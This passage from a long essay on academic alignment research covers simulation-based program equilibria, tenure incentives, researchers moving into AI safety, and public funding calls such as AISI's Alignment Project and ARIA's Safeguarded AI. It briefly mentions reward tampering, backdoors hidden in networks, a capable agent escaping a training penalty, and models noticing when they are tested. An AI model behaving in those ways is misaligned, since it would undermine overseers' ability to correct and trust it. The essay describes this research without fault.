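A program that always defects can exploit this method with probability *p*. Suppose each player gets 3 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection, and a lone defector gets 5. Against a program with *p* at 0.05, a constant defector averages 0.05 × 5 + 0.95 × 1 = 1.2, much less than the 3 it could get by cooperating. With *p* at 0.6, it would average 3.4, more than it could get by cooperating. The designer therefore wants a small *p*, but a smaller *p* means a longer chain.

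Simulating every opponent no longer works when there are three players. If each program either stops, with probability 0.05, or simulates both of the others, each run starts 1.9 new ones on average, and the process has only about a 5 per cent chance of ever finishing. Simulating one opponent chosen at random doesn't always solve the problem. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, describe a game in which everyone gets 6 if all three cooperate. If player 2 defects alone, he gets 11. If player 3 punishes him by defecting too, he gets 8, and if player 1 also punishes him, he gets 5, so it takes both punishments to make defecting worse than cooperating. But if player 1 sees player 2 defect in a simulation, she can't tell whether he defected first or was punishing player 3, so she doesn't know whom to punish.

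Their solution gives all the programs the same list of random numbers. Each program counts how many numbers come before the first one below *p*, and treats the count as the number of earlier rounds in an imaginary repeated game. If the count is zero, it acts at once. Otherwise it simulates all the programs in each earlier round, by giving them the list with some numbers removed from the front. Every simulated program has a smaller count than the program that started it, so the process must end. Nothing in a simulated program's input distinguishes it from the real one, much like the situation of an agent in Newcomb's problem whose predictor runs a copy of her.

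Cooper and colleagues prove that programs of this type, if they share random numbers, can sustain any achievable outcome that gives every player more than the others could limit them to. Game theorists call this kind of result a folk theorem. Without shared random numbers, no simulation-based program can achieve all of these outcomes, and exactly which ones such programs can achieve is an open question.

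### Proofs and simulations

FairBot, the program that cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will, solves the same two-player problem by logic instead of chance. Researchers around MIRI worked out this approach in a 2014 paper but ignored limits on the length of the proof search. The approach relies on Löb's theorem, and Andrew Critch later proved a version of the theorem for searches that have to stop after a fixed length. Real programs can therefore do what the idealised ones do if their limits are high enough. *The Journal of Symbolic Logic*, a leading journal for mathematical logicians, published Critch's result in 2019.

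A FairBot doesn't need random numbers, and it never cooperates with a program that always defects, provided its proof system is sound. But it has to prove something about its opponent's code. Cooper and colleagues point out that this may be difficult or impossible if the opponent is a large neural network, whereas anyone who can run the network can simulate it. They also suggest that the programs could be prompts that people write for language models to carry out. Both points make the simulation approach more practical.

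Studying programs that cooperate by simulation won't help with another problem that Löb's theorem creates, how a program can trust its own successor, because these programs don't reason about themselves at all. That problem is the subject of MIRI's theorem-proving paper. Critch's paper kept the problem of self-reference, which logicians already had tools for, so it fit in a logic journal. Oesterheld's paper kept the problem of cooperation and was accepted in game theory for the same reason.

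### How much of the original subject remained

The Carnegie Mellon group still works on some of the forums' hard questions. In 2023 Oesterheld and Conitzer, together with MIRI's Abram Demski, published a theory of rational choice for agents that don't know all the consequences of what they believe. It applies an idea close to logical induction to decisions, including games against opponents who can predict the agent. It appeared at TARK, the conference that also published the short version of logical induction. But Tewolde describes his interests as algorithmic game theory and reinforcement learning with several agents, and his methods as optimisation, complexity theory and deep learning. These are ordinary topics in a computer science department, which will help him get a job, but they also leave a student free to drop the more philosophical questions whenever those questions stop leading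 to theorems.

Much of the work from Canberra also became conventional. Hutter's conference papers from 2018 and 2019 include results on when standard learning methods converge, which learning theorists would value even if they had never heard of AIXI. But researchers kept returning to the problem of an agent inside its own world. Catt and colleagues developed Self-AIXI, an agent that predicts its own future actions as well as its observations. This raises the grain of truth problem again, since the agent's own policy has to be among the policies it considers possible for itself. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) solves this problem with reflective oracles, which MIRI had proposed ten years earlier for almost the same question. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* argues that Self-AIXI still doesn't treat itself as part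 of its environment, and tries to build agents that do.

Neither group's main theory deals with where an agent's goals come from. AIXI receives its reward from outside, and a player in a program game starts with a table of payoffs. Game theory and learning theory both take these as given, while much of conceptual alignment research is about whether anybody could specify them correctly. Everitt's work on tampering is an exception, and so is a 2025 paper by Michael Cohen, Hutter, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, published at the same conference as the grain of truth result. Companies often train a language model for reward while penalising it for moving too far from a model that imitates people. Cohen and his co-authors used the mathematics behind AIXI to argue that this penalty may fail to restrain a very capable agent, because in a situation it hasn't seen before, a good imitator always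 assigns some probability to a person doing something strange.

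## Tenure and the researchers who stayed, divided their time or left

Stuart Russell and Vincent Conitzer were already full professors when they founded their groups, so neither had to win a permanent post with research on advanced AI. People often blame tenure for the fact that few younger academics work on conceptual alignment. Their argument has three premises:

- A junior academic needs papers that her department recognises as good work in its field.
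- Conceptual alignment research produces such papers slowly, or never.
- Hardly any established professors know the subject well enough to write the outside letters.

If all three are true, an assistant professor who wants to keep her job will work on something else. Suppose, purely for illustration, that someone working on a hard conceptual problem has a 10 per cent chance each year of getting a result her department would recognise. The chance that she still has nothing after *n* years is

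$$0.9^n,$$

which is 53 per cent after a six-year probation and only 4 per cent after 30 years. A problem that would be reckless for her to take on before tenure could be quite sensible afterwards. The argument therefore predicts that academics will move towards this work once their jobs are safe.

### How departments decide

*When tenure fails* (Physics Today, 2023) is based on a journalist's interviews with a few dozen academics in physics and neighbouring fields who had been denied tenure, left before seeking it or served on tenure committees. Meg Urry, who directs an astronomy centre at Yale, says most top universities consider citations, prizes and invited talks as well as the usual publications, grants, teaching and reference letters. All of these except teaching depend largely on what other researchers think of the candidate's work.

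That supports the premise about recognised papers. But although senior colleagues commonly tell assistant professors to keep their research mainstream, Urry says that committees may then mark them down for not having changed the field. She thinks 5 to 10 per cent of candidates are so good that they have to get tenure, a similar share have clearly done too little, and the rest could go either way. For a candidate in that middle group, one colleague who doesn't see the point of her research could be decisive.

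Two of the risks in the article are especially relevant to a new subject. A department can lose interest in a field it hired someone to build. David Meltzer, whom Iowa State University hired to set up research on physics education, partly blames such a loss of interest for the denial of his tenure in 2004. A department may also welcome an assistant professor while an outside body pays the salary, then drop the person when it would have to pay the salary itself. Donors have funded much of the academic work on alignment, so a junior researcher in the field could easily face both risks.

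A 2012 study by Deborah Kaminski and Cheryl Geisler tracked 2,966 assistant professors in science and engineering at 14 American universities. About 64 per cent were promoted to associate professor at the same university, which usually comes with tenure. Many faculty later left, and the median time to departure was 10.9 years.

The success rate among people who reach a tenure decision is often much higher. An astronomer at Columbia puts it at 96 per cent across his university, and an administrator at Arizona cites more than 90 per cent for the College of Science in 2008–19. If rates like these held at the 14 universities, about 67 to 71 of every 100 assistant professors would have reached a decision, and three to seven would have been refused tenure. The other 30 or so would have left earlier. This calculation is rough because it mixes different universities, but it fits what administrators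 told the magazine. In ten years, the physics department at Penn State granted tenure to nine people and refused nobody, but "gently" urged two others to move on.

Departments also differ a great deal. In a department of constant size, suppose probation lasts six years, a tenured career lasts 30, and nobody leaves early or arrives with tenure. The share of assistant professors the department can keep is then

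$$\frac{\text{tenured professors}}{\text{assistant professors}} \times \frac{6}{30}.$$

A department with five tenured professors for each assistant professor can keep all its assistant professors, while one with equal numbers can keep one in five. Several physicists remember roughly the latter rate at Princeton and a few other elite universities around 1981. An unusual research topic is much riskier in a department that can keep only one in five.

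None of this measures the effect of working on alignment. Kaminski and Geisler's cohort contains no philosophy departments, and a promotion rate for all of science and engineering can't show whether people with unconventional topics did worse than their colleagues. The rate also leaves out the people the argument is about, who were put off by the prospect of a tenure review and either changed topic before they were hired or never applied.

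### Slow results and scarce letter-writers

Some conceptual alignment research is published at a normal pace, including Dylan Hadfield-Menell's work on assistance games. MIT has since promoted him to associate professor. The premise that this research produces papers slowly is more plausible for questions that researchers can't yet state precisely.

A department could wait a long time for a theorem in agent foundations. A comment on *mathematicians are feeling the doom*, a 2026 LessWrong post by an academic mathematician, explains the difficulty well. The commenter thinks many of the field's problems are either ill-defined or too hard. Proofs about arbitrary programs are hard because programs are so varied and complicated, and specialists in computability make progress by choosing areas with more structure. For other problems, such as the one about false mathematical statements that functional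 decision theory leaves open, somebody needs to argue for the properties a solution should have before a mathematician can prove anything.

Another commenter on the post complains that people are unwilling to stay with an unresolved question for years while keeping its full difficulty in view. If so, tenure can't be the whole explanation, because many people who have tried these problems worked at nonprofits or alone and never faced a tenure committee. They still had to satisfy funders, and perhaps their own wish for progress.

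The shortage of people who can write tenure letters has eased, at least in computer science. In 2016 a reviewer thought only about 20 people were equipped for MIRI's theorem-proving work. Ten years later the Alignment Journal, a new journal for the field, recruited editors and advisers who are professors at MIT, Stanford, Carnegie Mellon and University College London. These professors mostly work on learning theory, game theory and related subjects. Vanessa Kosoy, the editor whose research is probably closest to MIRI's old programme, works at nonprofits, and tenure committees usually prefer letters from professors. So an assistant professor studying cooperation between programs can probably find enough suitable referees, but one studying how an agent can trust its successor may not.

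### Scott Aaronson

Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, is known for his work in quantum computing and computational complexity, the study of how much time and memory it takes to solve a problem. He had known about the AI risk community since about 2005 but kept his distance until 2022, when he took leave to work on safety at OpenAI. He reserved 30 per cent of his time for his research centre and students in Texas.

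In *OpenAI!*, Aaronson explains why he waited. He hadn't seen what anyone could usefully do about a future superintelligence when people knew so little about it. He also wanted systems such as GPT-3 to point to if anyone questioned whether the subject was real. He can think of almost no research programmes that succeeded over decades against the opposition of mainstream scientists, so he thinks the best time to join a fringe field is when one can see how it will become mainstream. He admits this reasoning may be self-serving.

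His job was already secure, so concern about tenure can't explain why he hesitated in the years just before he moved. He still cared about other scientists' opinions and about having a suitable problem. When readers of his blog asked what it would take to get him to work on alignment, he said he needed a technical question, even a small one, that he had an unusual angle on and might be able to answer. He had a terrible record of working on things just because he felt he should.

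One of his first ideas was a theory of learning in environments where a single wrong query could kill the learner. A commenter replied that planning almost optimally over a long period is NP-hard in dangerous environments, so most computer scientists expect that no fast general method exists. Fast methods exist for safe environments, including Thompson sampling, which Jan Leike and his co-authors had used to improve on AIXI. A complexity theorist can start on this kind of question without first settling what an agent is.

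Aaronson planned to spend one year at OpenAI but stayed for two, according to World Science Festival's *Scott Aaronson*. When Filan (2023) interviewed him, he was working on a watermark, a hidden statistical signal that would let a detector recognise text from a language model. He later told a reader that OpenAI never deployed it, partly because the company feared losing customers.

Aaronson has since started an alignment group in Texas. Good Ventures records a grant of $1,650,000 over three years for research on AI safety and complexity theory. In *Theoretical Computer Science for AI Alignment … and More*, Aaronson says he already has two doctoral students working on alignment and invites others to apply through the ordinary computer science programme. The students study how to interpret neural networks, how someone could hide a backdoor in one, and when a network's training will carry over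 to unfamiliar situations. He also wants the group to advise alignment researchers on problems in theoretical computer science.

This is roughly what the tenure argument predicts a secure professor will do, except that it happened late and with outside funding. The work also isn't agent foundations. Aaronson expects theory to contribute less to alignment than experiments do, but when he joined OpenAI, Ilya Sutskever and others persuaded him that safety requires knowing what people can prove, whereas in most of machine learning it is enough that a method worked when somebody tried it.

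### Jacob Tsimerman

Tsimerman, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, won the Fields Medal on 23 July 2026 and announced that he was joining OpenAI to work on safety. Every four years, the medal goes to at most four mathematicians, all under 40.

His career suggests that academic incentives don't end with a permanent post. By 2023 he had won two major prizes, and no university was likely to dismiss him. But he told Quanta Magazine (*Sometimes Being First Means Seeing the End Before Anyone Else*, 2026) that as his last chance at the medal approached, he gave up fun side projects for "high-return" ones that he thought would count with the judges. For one of these, he spent several months on dense calculations he had been avoiding.

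He had started working on safety before he won the medal. In 2025 he and Andrew Critch published a paper classifying the ways AI could lead to the death of most or all of humanity. He also had reasons other than the medal to move when he did. In an interview reported in the Hungarian article *Elnyerte a matematika Nobel-díját, aztán bejelentette, hogy az OpenAI-hoz igazol* (Qubit, 2026), he said he had waited for years to see whether AI would become as useful as some researchers claimed. He then watched it solve problems he might have worked on himself.

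Tsimerman told the Toronto Star that the best place for him to work on safety was inside a machine learning laboratory, according to BetaKit's *U of T professor Jacob Tsimerman, who won math’s highest prize*. If he is right, a university couldn't have kept him by changing how it rewards papers.

Reports differ on whether he has left Toronto. BetaKit says he is leaving the university, but Globes' *כוכב המתמטיקה שחושש מבינה מלאכותית אך הצטרף ל־OpenAI* (2026), a Hebrew translation of a Wall Street Journal profile, says he is taking leave. The Alignment Journal, where he is an adviser, lists him at both Toronto and OpenAI, which is consistent with his being on leave.

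He describes current safety practice as asking a model to be good, checking whether it is, and more or less stopping there if it behaves for long enough. He would like stricter tests in which a model can't perform certain operations until other conditions hold, though he concedes this is much easier said than done. He also hopes mathematicians can prove that large systems of AI agents won't act in unintended ways. That could become fairly pure conceptual alignment research, but he has barely begun, and a company will have a say in what he publishes.

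### Daniel Murfet

Murfet had a permanent post at the University of Melbourne, where he worked on algebraic geometry and mathematical logic before turning to statistical learning theory. The Alignment Journal gives his rank as Lecturer, which it compares to a tenured professor in the United States. He left academia in early 2025 to direct research at Timaeus, an AI safety nonprofit, according to *Daniel Murfet (Dan)*, a profile on the website of MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers.

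Before that, he had used his secure post to change subject. When Filan (2024), in *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*, interviewed him, he was still at Melbourne and working on singular learning theory, a general mathematical theory of Bayesian statistics. In classical statistics, a model with *d* adjustable parameters pays a penalty for complexity of about (*d*/2) log *n* when it learns from *n* examples. This assumes that the model's error rises like the sides of a bowl as the parameters move away from their best values. In a neural network, many different settings of the parameters give exactly the same behaviour, so the bottom of the bowl is flat in some directions. Singular learning theory replaces *d*/2 with a number λ, which depends on how much room there is near the bottom. If *V*(ε) is the volume of parameter settings whose error is within ε of the best, then, ignoring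 logarithmic factors,

$$V(\varepsilon) \approx c\,\varepsilon^{\lambda}.$$

A model with one parameter *w* and error *w*² has error below ε when *w* lies between −√ε and √ε, so the volume is 2ε^(1/2) and λ is 1/2, the classical value. If the error is *w*⁴, the volume is 2ε^(1/4) and λ is 1/4. The flatter model counts as simpler, although both have one parameter.

In a forum comment, Murfet points out that anyone who knows calculus can write down this definition. Computing λ may require resolution of singularities, a major technique in algebraic geometry. He could therefore apply a tool from his old field to a problem about neural networks, and a mathematics department could recognise what he was doing.

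His permanent post gave him the freedom to change direction, as tenure is meant to, but it didn't keep him at the university. The MATS profile doesn't give his reason for leaving. His case is also weak evidence about agent foundations, because in another comment he describes his safety research as different from it, although he defends the subject when asked about it. He has kept some academic ties. In late 2025 he helped organise the University of Sydney's *Mathematical Science of AI Safety*, a programme for mathematicians who want to contribute but don't know where to start. Its seminars included one by Cole Wyeth on Solomonoff induction, the weighting of programs by length that AIXI uses.

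### Why security isn't enough

Aaronson, Tsimerman and Murfet are well known in alignment because they moved into it, so they are a poor sample of academics with secure jobs. Thousands of tenured mathematicians, philosophers and computer scientists could have taken up conceptual alignment research and did not. *mathematicians are feeling the doom* reports that its author knows of only one other academic mathematician, Tsimerman, who writes about the risk of human extinction from AI. If fear of losing a job were the main obstacle, one would expect more academics to change subject once they had tenure.

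Probation may still influence what researchers work on after tenure. Someone who spends six years on questions that colleagues admire will probably come to like those questions, and people who never liked them may have left by then. A professor's tenure also doesn't protect her students, who will need their own publications and recommendation letters. She can risk ten years on an ill-defined problem, but it is harder to ask a doctoral student to do the same. Tsimerman has stopped taking graduate students because he worries that he would be preparing them for careers in mathematics that may no longer exist.

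Companies also attract senior academics for reasons other than safety. Ken Ono took leave from an endowed chair at the University of Virginia to become the founding mathematician at Axiom Math, a startup that builds AI tools to check proofs. In Physics Today's *Q&A* (2026), he recalls wondering whether he would serve science better by writing 20 more papers for specialists or by taking part in the changes under way. The mathematician who wrote the LessWrong post says that top researchers are going to OpenAI without having thought about extinction for five minutes. So a professor's departure for an AI company is only weak evidence that universities are hostile to alignment research in particular.

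For established researchers, a supply of well-posed problems may matter more than job security. Aaronson needed a well-posed problem before he would start, and the organisers in Sydney had noticed the same need among mathematicians. Lionel Levine is trying to meet that need with a public collection of open problems in eight research agendas, which he announced in a comment on the LessWrong post. Claude and GPT generated more than 100 pages of it while he was writing his survey. The collection should help with problems that someone can already state as mathematics, but it won't help much where finding the right statement is most of the work.

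### What a young researcher should do

In the newsletter post *academia and rationality pt 2*, Nottingham, a young alignment researcher, discusses with a friend whether to pursue an academic career. Nottingham wants to lead research and thinks it would take another six or seven years to become a professor. But Nottingham already mentors people in alignment, and calls it "a deeply unhealthy field" for letting 21-year-olds do so. The friend replies that graduate students can mentor people too, but doubts that an academic career makes sense for someone in AI safety.

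The best reason to do a doctorate is probably supervision, which MIRI's researchers lacked. A newcomer working alone can easily spend a year on a badly chosen definition. A doctoral student also usually has several years of funding. An independent researcher can start at once on whatever question seems most important, whether or not a department would like it. But they have to keep persuading funders and may find nobody who will read a proof closely.

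A doctorate need not be the first step towards tenure, though it is treated as one in much of this disagreement. Paul Christiano, once Aaronson's undergraduate student, took a doctorate in quantum computing at Berkeley while working part-time on AI safety. He then switched to safety full time and later founded ARC. Eric Neyman joined ARC after a doctorate in computer science at Columbia. Neither had to spend six years trying to impress a tenure committee. ARC also takes graduate students and postdoctoral researchers for visits of about ten weeks, so a student can try the work before deciding whether to leave.

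The choice also depends on how quickly AI improves. Tsimerman expects AI to be better than mathematicians at mathematics within two years. If he is right, the profession will have changed greatly by the time a student who begins a five-year doctorate in 2026 finishes it. An independent researcher who spends those years proving theorems by hand would be no better off. Both would do better to practise judging which definitions are worth proving things about, so a student has reason to ask whether a prospective supervisor can teach that.

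## Public grant agencies and theoretical alignment proposals

A professor who wants to train doctoral students in agent foundations has to find money to pay them. Private donors supplied much of the money for the groups at Oxford, Berkeley and Prague. Public agencies spend far more on research than these donors, and do so every year, so the field would be much more secure if its proposals could win ordinary public grants.

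### How a research council decides

A research council is a public body that awards research money on the advice of researchers. Examples include the US National Science Foundation (NSF) and its counterparts in Britain and Australia. An applicant typically submits a proposal of about fifteen pages to one of the council's programmes, setting out a question, a method, a timetable and a budget. An official then picks reviewers, usually specialists in the programme's field.

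NSF reviewers judge each proposal on its intellectual merit (how much it could advance knowledge) and its broader impacts (how it might benefit society). They rate it on a five-step scale from poor to excellent. A panel then discusses the proposals and sorts them into rough order, and a programme officer decides which ones to recommend. The officer can recommend a proposal that the panel ranked lower, but has to justify it.

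Reviewers also want to know whether the project will work. Even if a council doesn't formally require preliminary results, an applicant with a pilot experiment or a first theorem looks much safer than one without. Researchers therefore often apply for money to finish something they have already half done. This works poorly when the main difficulty is finding the right definition. Anyone who had thought of the market criterion behind logical induction before applying for a grant would already have done much of the hardest work.

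One sceptical reviewer can do a lot of damage when money is short. Suppose three reviewers score proposals out of 5, and the council can afford only those that average above 4.2. A proposal with scores of 5, 5 and 2 averages 4.0 and fails, while one with 5, 4 and 4 averages 4.3 and succeeds. Or suppose a proposal needs the support of all three reviewers, who decide independently. If each has an 80 per cent chance of supporting it, it succeeds about half the time:

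$$0.8^3 \approx 0.51, \qquad\qquad 0.5^3 \approx 0.13.$$

If a proposal on an unfamiliar subject needs the support of all three reviewers, and each has only a 50 per cent chance of supporting it, it succeeds about one time in eight. Open Philanthropy didn't need its advisers to agree when it expanded MIRI's funding in 2017.

### A proposal on logical uncertainty

A hypothetical proposal covers three years of work on logical uncertainty, with salaries for a postdoctoral researcher and a doctoral student. The applicants want to find a version of logical induction that gives useful answers in a reasonable time, and to argue that the criterion it satisfies is the right one.

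A computer science panel would understand the search for a faster algorithm. Its theorists would want a precise target, such as a limit on how long the market takes to price a certain class of statements to within five cents, and would hope the applicants had already solved a special case. A machine learning panellist might point out that language models can already estimate how likely a mathematical statement is to be true, and ask for a comparison. Few panellists would know how to score the argument about the criterion, and some would probably treat it as an overlong introduction.

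Philosophers would find that argument more familiar. Ian Hacking wrote about logical uncertainty in 1967, and epistemologists know the difficulty as the problem of logical omniscience. A philosophy panel could judge whether the applicants had answered the existing objections. But few of its members could check a long proof about polynomial-time traders, and they might wonder why a philosophy project needed an algorithm.

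The applicants could split the project in two and send each panel the part it understood, which would give both parts a better chance of funding. But the argument about the criterion is meant to guide the search for an algorithm, and a failed search might show that the criterion is wrong. Two projects in different departments, with different deadlines and referees, could easily lose that connection.

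### Evidence on interdisciplinary and novel proposals

Applicants to the Australian Research Council label their proposals with codes from a classification of research fields, in which broad divisions branch into narrower subjects. In *Interdisciplinary research has consistently lower funding success*, Lindell Bromham, Russell Dinnage and Xia Hua (2016) used this classification to measure how far apart each proposal's fields were. A proposal that combined algebra with philosophy would score much higher than one that combined two branches of algebra.

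"Interdisciplinary research has consistently lower funding success" (Bromham, Dinnage and Hua, Nature, 2016) analysed 18,476 proposals submitted over five years to the Australian Research Council's Discovery programme, including rejected ones. The more interdisciplinary a proposal was, the less likely it was to get funding. This was still true after controlling for the number of collaborators, the main field and the type of university.

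The imagined proposal combines mathematical logic, AI and philosophy, which belong to three separate top-level divisions, so it would be near the interdisciplinary end of the scale. But proposals that combine distant fields might be weaker on average, so the Australian figures don't prove that reviewers were unfair.

Kevin Boudreau, Eva Guinan and colleagues (2016) got round part of this problem with an experiment, reported in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*. They randomly assigned 150 medical research proposals to 142 researchers for evaluation, giving 2,130 evaluator-proposal pairs. The same proposal went to some researchers who worked close to its subject and others who didn't, so the team could compare the two groups' scores on the same proposals.

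Evaluators gave lower scores to proposals close to their own expertise and to highly novel proposals, which the researchers identified by keyword combinations new to the research literature. The novelty result is harder to interpret because novel proposals may also have had more real flaws. Both results come from medicine, where people judge evidence quite differently than mathematicians or philosophers do.

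If the result on expertise carries over, filling a panel with specialists may not solve the problem. Specialists would understand the proposal on logical uncertainty better than anyone else, but they would also know its weaknesses and might score it more harshly than an interested outsider would.

### The National Science Foundation's safety programme

In February 2023, NSF invited proposals specifically on the safety of machine learning in *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023). It ran the programme with Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, and proposals were due in May 2023 and January 2024. Open Philanthropy recommended a $5 million grant to NSF, which would pass the money on to researchers.

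A learning-enabled system relies on machine learning, as a self-driving car does. NSF wanted foundational research that would lead to the design and implementation of systems that people can be highly confident are safe. It stressed robustness to extreme events and monitoring for anomalous behaviour. By "foundational", it meant research that engineers could build on. An applicant proposing to study what an agent is would have had to explain how the answer would help someone build an agent.

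NSF later announced $10.9 million in awards. According to ExecutiveGov, a news site about government business, 11 projects shared the money, an average of about $1 million each. Open Philanthropy's contribution equalled nearly half of the total, although some of it may have paid for other awards. NSF mainly funds universities, and it used the type of call that its panels and programme officers normally handle. Departments can therefore recognise a grant like this much more easily than a private donation, even if a donor supplied part of the money.

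The projects that ExecutiveGov describes are on machine learning, and none is agent foundations. One uses distributional reinforcement learning, in which a system learns the whole range of rewards an action might bring as well as the average. Suppose one plan earns 10 points 99 per cent of the time and loses 500 otherwise, while another always earns 4. The risky plan has the higher average, 4.9, but a designer worried about extreme events would want the system to notice the possible loss of 500. This is serious theoretical work on safety, and a machine learning department would have recognised it without a special call for proposals.

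NSF has since archived the programme, and its next one may be quite different. Granted AI, a company that sells help with grant applications, reported in 2026 that NSF and DARPA were planning a forum called AI Forge to "fund, guide, and manage" university-led projects. The projects would cost between $750,000 and $3 million each and cover interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), control and robustness to attack. The plans, which were still open to outside comment, also leave out agent foundations.

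### The Alignment Project

In July 2025, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), part of the British government's science and technology department, opened a funding call specifically for alignment research, called the Alignment Project. It started with just over £15 million from a group of governments, companies and charities. By the time AISI announced the winners, new partners had brought this to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, according to AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. That was large for the field. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* estimates that Open Philanthropy, the biggest private funder, had spent about $12 million on technical alignment and oversight projects in the previous year.

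AISI asked how to stop AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions they attempt, and how to design systems that don't attempt them. It divided these problems into questions for separate disciplines, so specialists could go straight to the questions for their own field. AISI's *Our priority research areas* lists the disciplines roughly from most theoretical to most empirical. In a post on the Alignment Forum, AISI wrote that it had deliberately chosen areas it thought the AI safety community underrated.

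Applicants first had to describe the problem in no more than 500 words. They also listed up to five earlier pieces of work, which could include preprints, patents or products, so a researcher without many journal articles could still show a record. AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* gives five criteria:

- the proposal is relevant to alignment;
- it is feasible within its timetable and budget;
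- it goes beyond small improvements to existing work;
- it will produce tangible outputs that somebody can use;
- the team has the expertise and track record to deliver it.

AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025), a document for applicants, explained that a proposal had to meet all five criteria. AISI had no preference between theory and experiment. But an applicant proposing work on logical uncertainty would still have had to name a tangible output and describe how people would use it, which is easier for a new training method than for a new definition.

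AISI received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. Its own alignment experts screened the first statements, and AISI shortlisted 101 applicants. Each then worked with one of the experts for several weeks to improve the plan and the budget. AISI kept the final panel separate from these experts so that nobody would judge a proposal they had helped to write. Outside reviewers and a board then chose 60 projects, fewer than one in thirteen of all applications and about three in five of those shortlisted.

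Applicants with a promising idea but a vague plan could get help before the final decision, which probably made preliminary results less important. This didn't help people whose idea looked unpromising in 500 words, and AISI gave no individual feedback to anyone it left off the shortlist.

The fund also had an advisory board, and most of the members AISI names are university professors, including the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser and the machine learning researcher Yoshua Bengio. LawZero, a nonprofit that Bengio founded, was among the winners. The advisers' role was to guide the programme's research focus, and AISI's rules required it to consider conflicts of interest throughout the assessment, but the case shows how few senior people can advise on a new subject without also competing for its money.

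Universities lead two of the three projects that AISI picked out to show the range of its awards. In one, the economists Dirk Bergemann at Yale, Stephen Morris at MIT and their colleagues study the control of AI using mechanism design, the economic theory of how rules and incentives affect behaviour. They are interested in what they call memory design, because a designer can deliberately make a machine forget something. For example, a machine that can't remember whether it has faced a choice before has to treat the first occasion and the tenth alike. This may let designers influence its behaviour in ways that wouldn't work on a person.

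This work is conceptual alignment research, since its value will depend largely on whether the models capture the right features of AI systems. It is also close to agent foundations, where researchers have long studied agents that can't tell which copy of themselves they are. But Bergemann and Morris hold chairs in economics, and an economics journal could publish their theorems even if no one used them to control an AI.

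The other university project, by Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford, applies ideas from physics to training, with the aim of making it easier to predict which of many possible solutions a network will learn. LawZero aims to build an AI system that proposes hypotheses and checks them, and to train the checking part to have as little agency as possible. Both projects have theoretical motives, but the researchers can test much of the work by training models.

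More plainly empirical projects also won funding. The ELLIS Institute (2026) in Tübingen got two years' funding for five researchers to study whether models can tell when people are testing them. Amii, an AI institute in Alberta, Canada, announced $165,000 for a one-year project, with an option for a second year, on why a model that starts out aligned can become misaligned in use.

The terms were less suitable for training new researchers. AISI recommended that most projects last 6 to 24 months, or only 4 to 6 months if it funded them directly. The money could support a doctoral student during the project but was not meant to cover a full four-year doctorate. Students could not lead an application unless the university employed them. AISI would normally pay monthly in arrears as researchers met milestones, and would end the agreement if the lead researcher moved to another university. Oxford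 had struggled to process simpler grants than these for the Future of Humanity Institute.

### Safeguarded AI

The British government also funds the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which gives individual programme directors more power. Each director proposes a scientific goal, gets a budget and picks teams to pursue it. David Dalrymple, a software engineer who had spent five years working out how mathematics could guarantee that AI is safe, was the first director of the Safeguarded AI programme. The programme has £59 million, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*.

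Under the original plan, an AI system would control something like an electricity grid only through a "gatekeeper", which would require a mathematical proof that the system's actions were safe. For this, researchers need a formal model of the grid, a precise statement of what must not happen, and a proof that it won't happen or is very unlikely to. ARIA opened a call for the theory behind all three in April 2024, with *Safeguarded AI* (2024).

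One kind of proof assigns a number *V* of zero or more to every state of the system. The number may go up or down, but its expected value at the next step must never be higher than its value now. A standard theorem then gives

$$\Pr(V \text{ ever reaches } c) \le \frac{V(\text{start})}{c}.$$

If the grid starts in a state where *V* is 1, and *V* is at least 100 in every state where the grid has failed, the chance that the grid ever fails is at most 1 per cent. Mathematicians call such a function a supermartingale. One of the teams, at the University of Birmingham, works on extending the method to more complicated requirements. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's updated plan from May 2026, Ammann explains that certificates like these are attractive because, although an AI system may need a long search to find one, a small, trusted program can check it with little computation.

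Referees in computer science can judge this work without having an opinion on superintelligence. The guarantee applies only to the model, though, and it depends on a definition of failure that somebody has to choose. Ammann expects that as machines do more of the proving, trust will depend on these definitions and assumptions, so people will have to examine them especially carefully. ARIA funded six other teams to study how the technology should fit into society, and it lists practical philosophy, economics and law among their backgrounds.

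Innovate UK Business Connect's *Safeguarded AI* (2024), a notice for applicants, listed a budget of up to £3.5 million for the first year of the theory call and an expected 10 to 16 awards. Applications closed on 28 May 2024, and ARIA promised decisions six weeks later, on 10 July. Shortlisted applicants could meet the programme director to address any remaining doubts before the final selection, an opportunity few research councils offer.

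ARIA now lists 22 theory projects, 16 of them hosted by universities. Most are on category theory, probability and program verification. Category theory is a branch of mathematics about how structures fit together, and ARIA hopes it will let researchers combine models of very different systems in one language. All three subjects were already academic fields. ARIA gave the researchers money and a shared goal, but a computer science department could have hired most of them anyway.

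Vanessa Kosoy's project on the learning theory of AI safety is the closest to agent foundations. It belongs to the Association of Long Term Existence and Resilience, a nonprofit. Kosoy wrote one of the papers that MIRI submitted for review in 2016. Much of her research concerns agents whose world is too complicated for them to store a full description of it. Every real agent is in this position if its world contains the agent itself. Her approach lets the agent leave some probabilities unspecified and prepare for the worst case.

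Suppose a machine can run a generator at full power, which is worth 10 on a normal day and −20 if there is a surge, or at low power, which is always worth 3. If it assigns a surge a probability of 0.2, full power is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 on average, so it chooses full power. If it can only place the probability between 0.1 and 0.3, full power might be worth as little as 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1, so a cautious machine chooses low power. Economists call this kind of ignorance Knightian uncertainty, and Ammann wants ARIA's modelling language to handle it alongside ordinary probability. Kosoy's work on such uncertainty therefore suited the programme, though few research councils would have had a panel qualified to assess it.

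Some university projects also overlap with agent foundations. Fernando Rosas at Sussex studies how to build models of the world at several levels of detail, which any limited agent needs to do. But the only project that clearly continues the older programme is outside the universities, so it is evidence that the state can fund agent foundations, not that a university can host it.

### Peer review or the missing call

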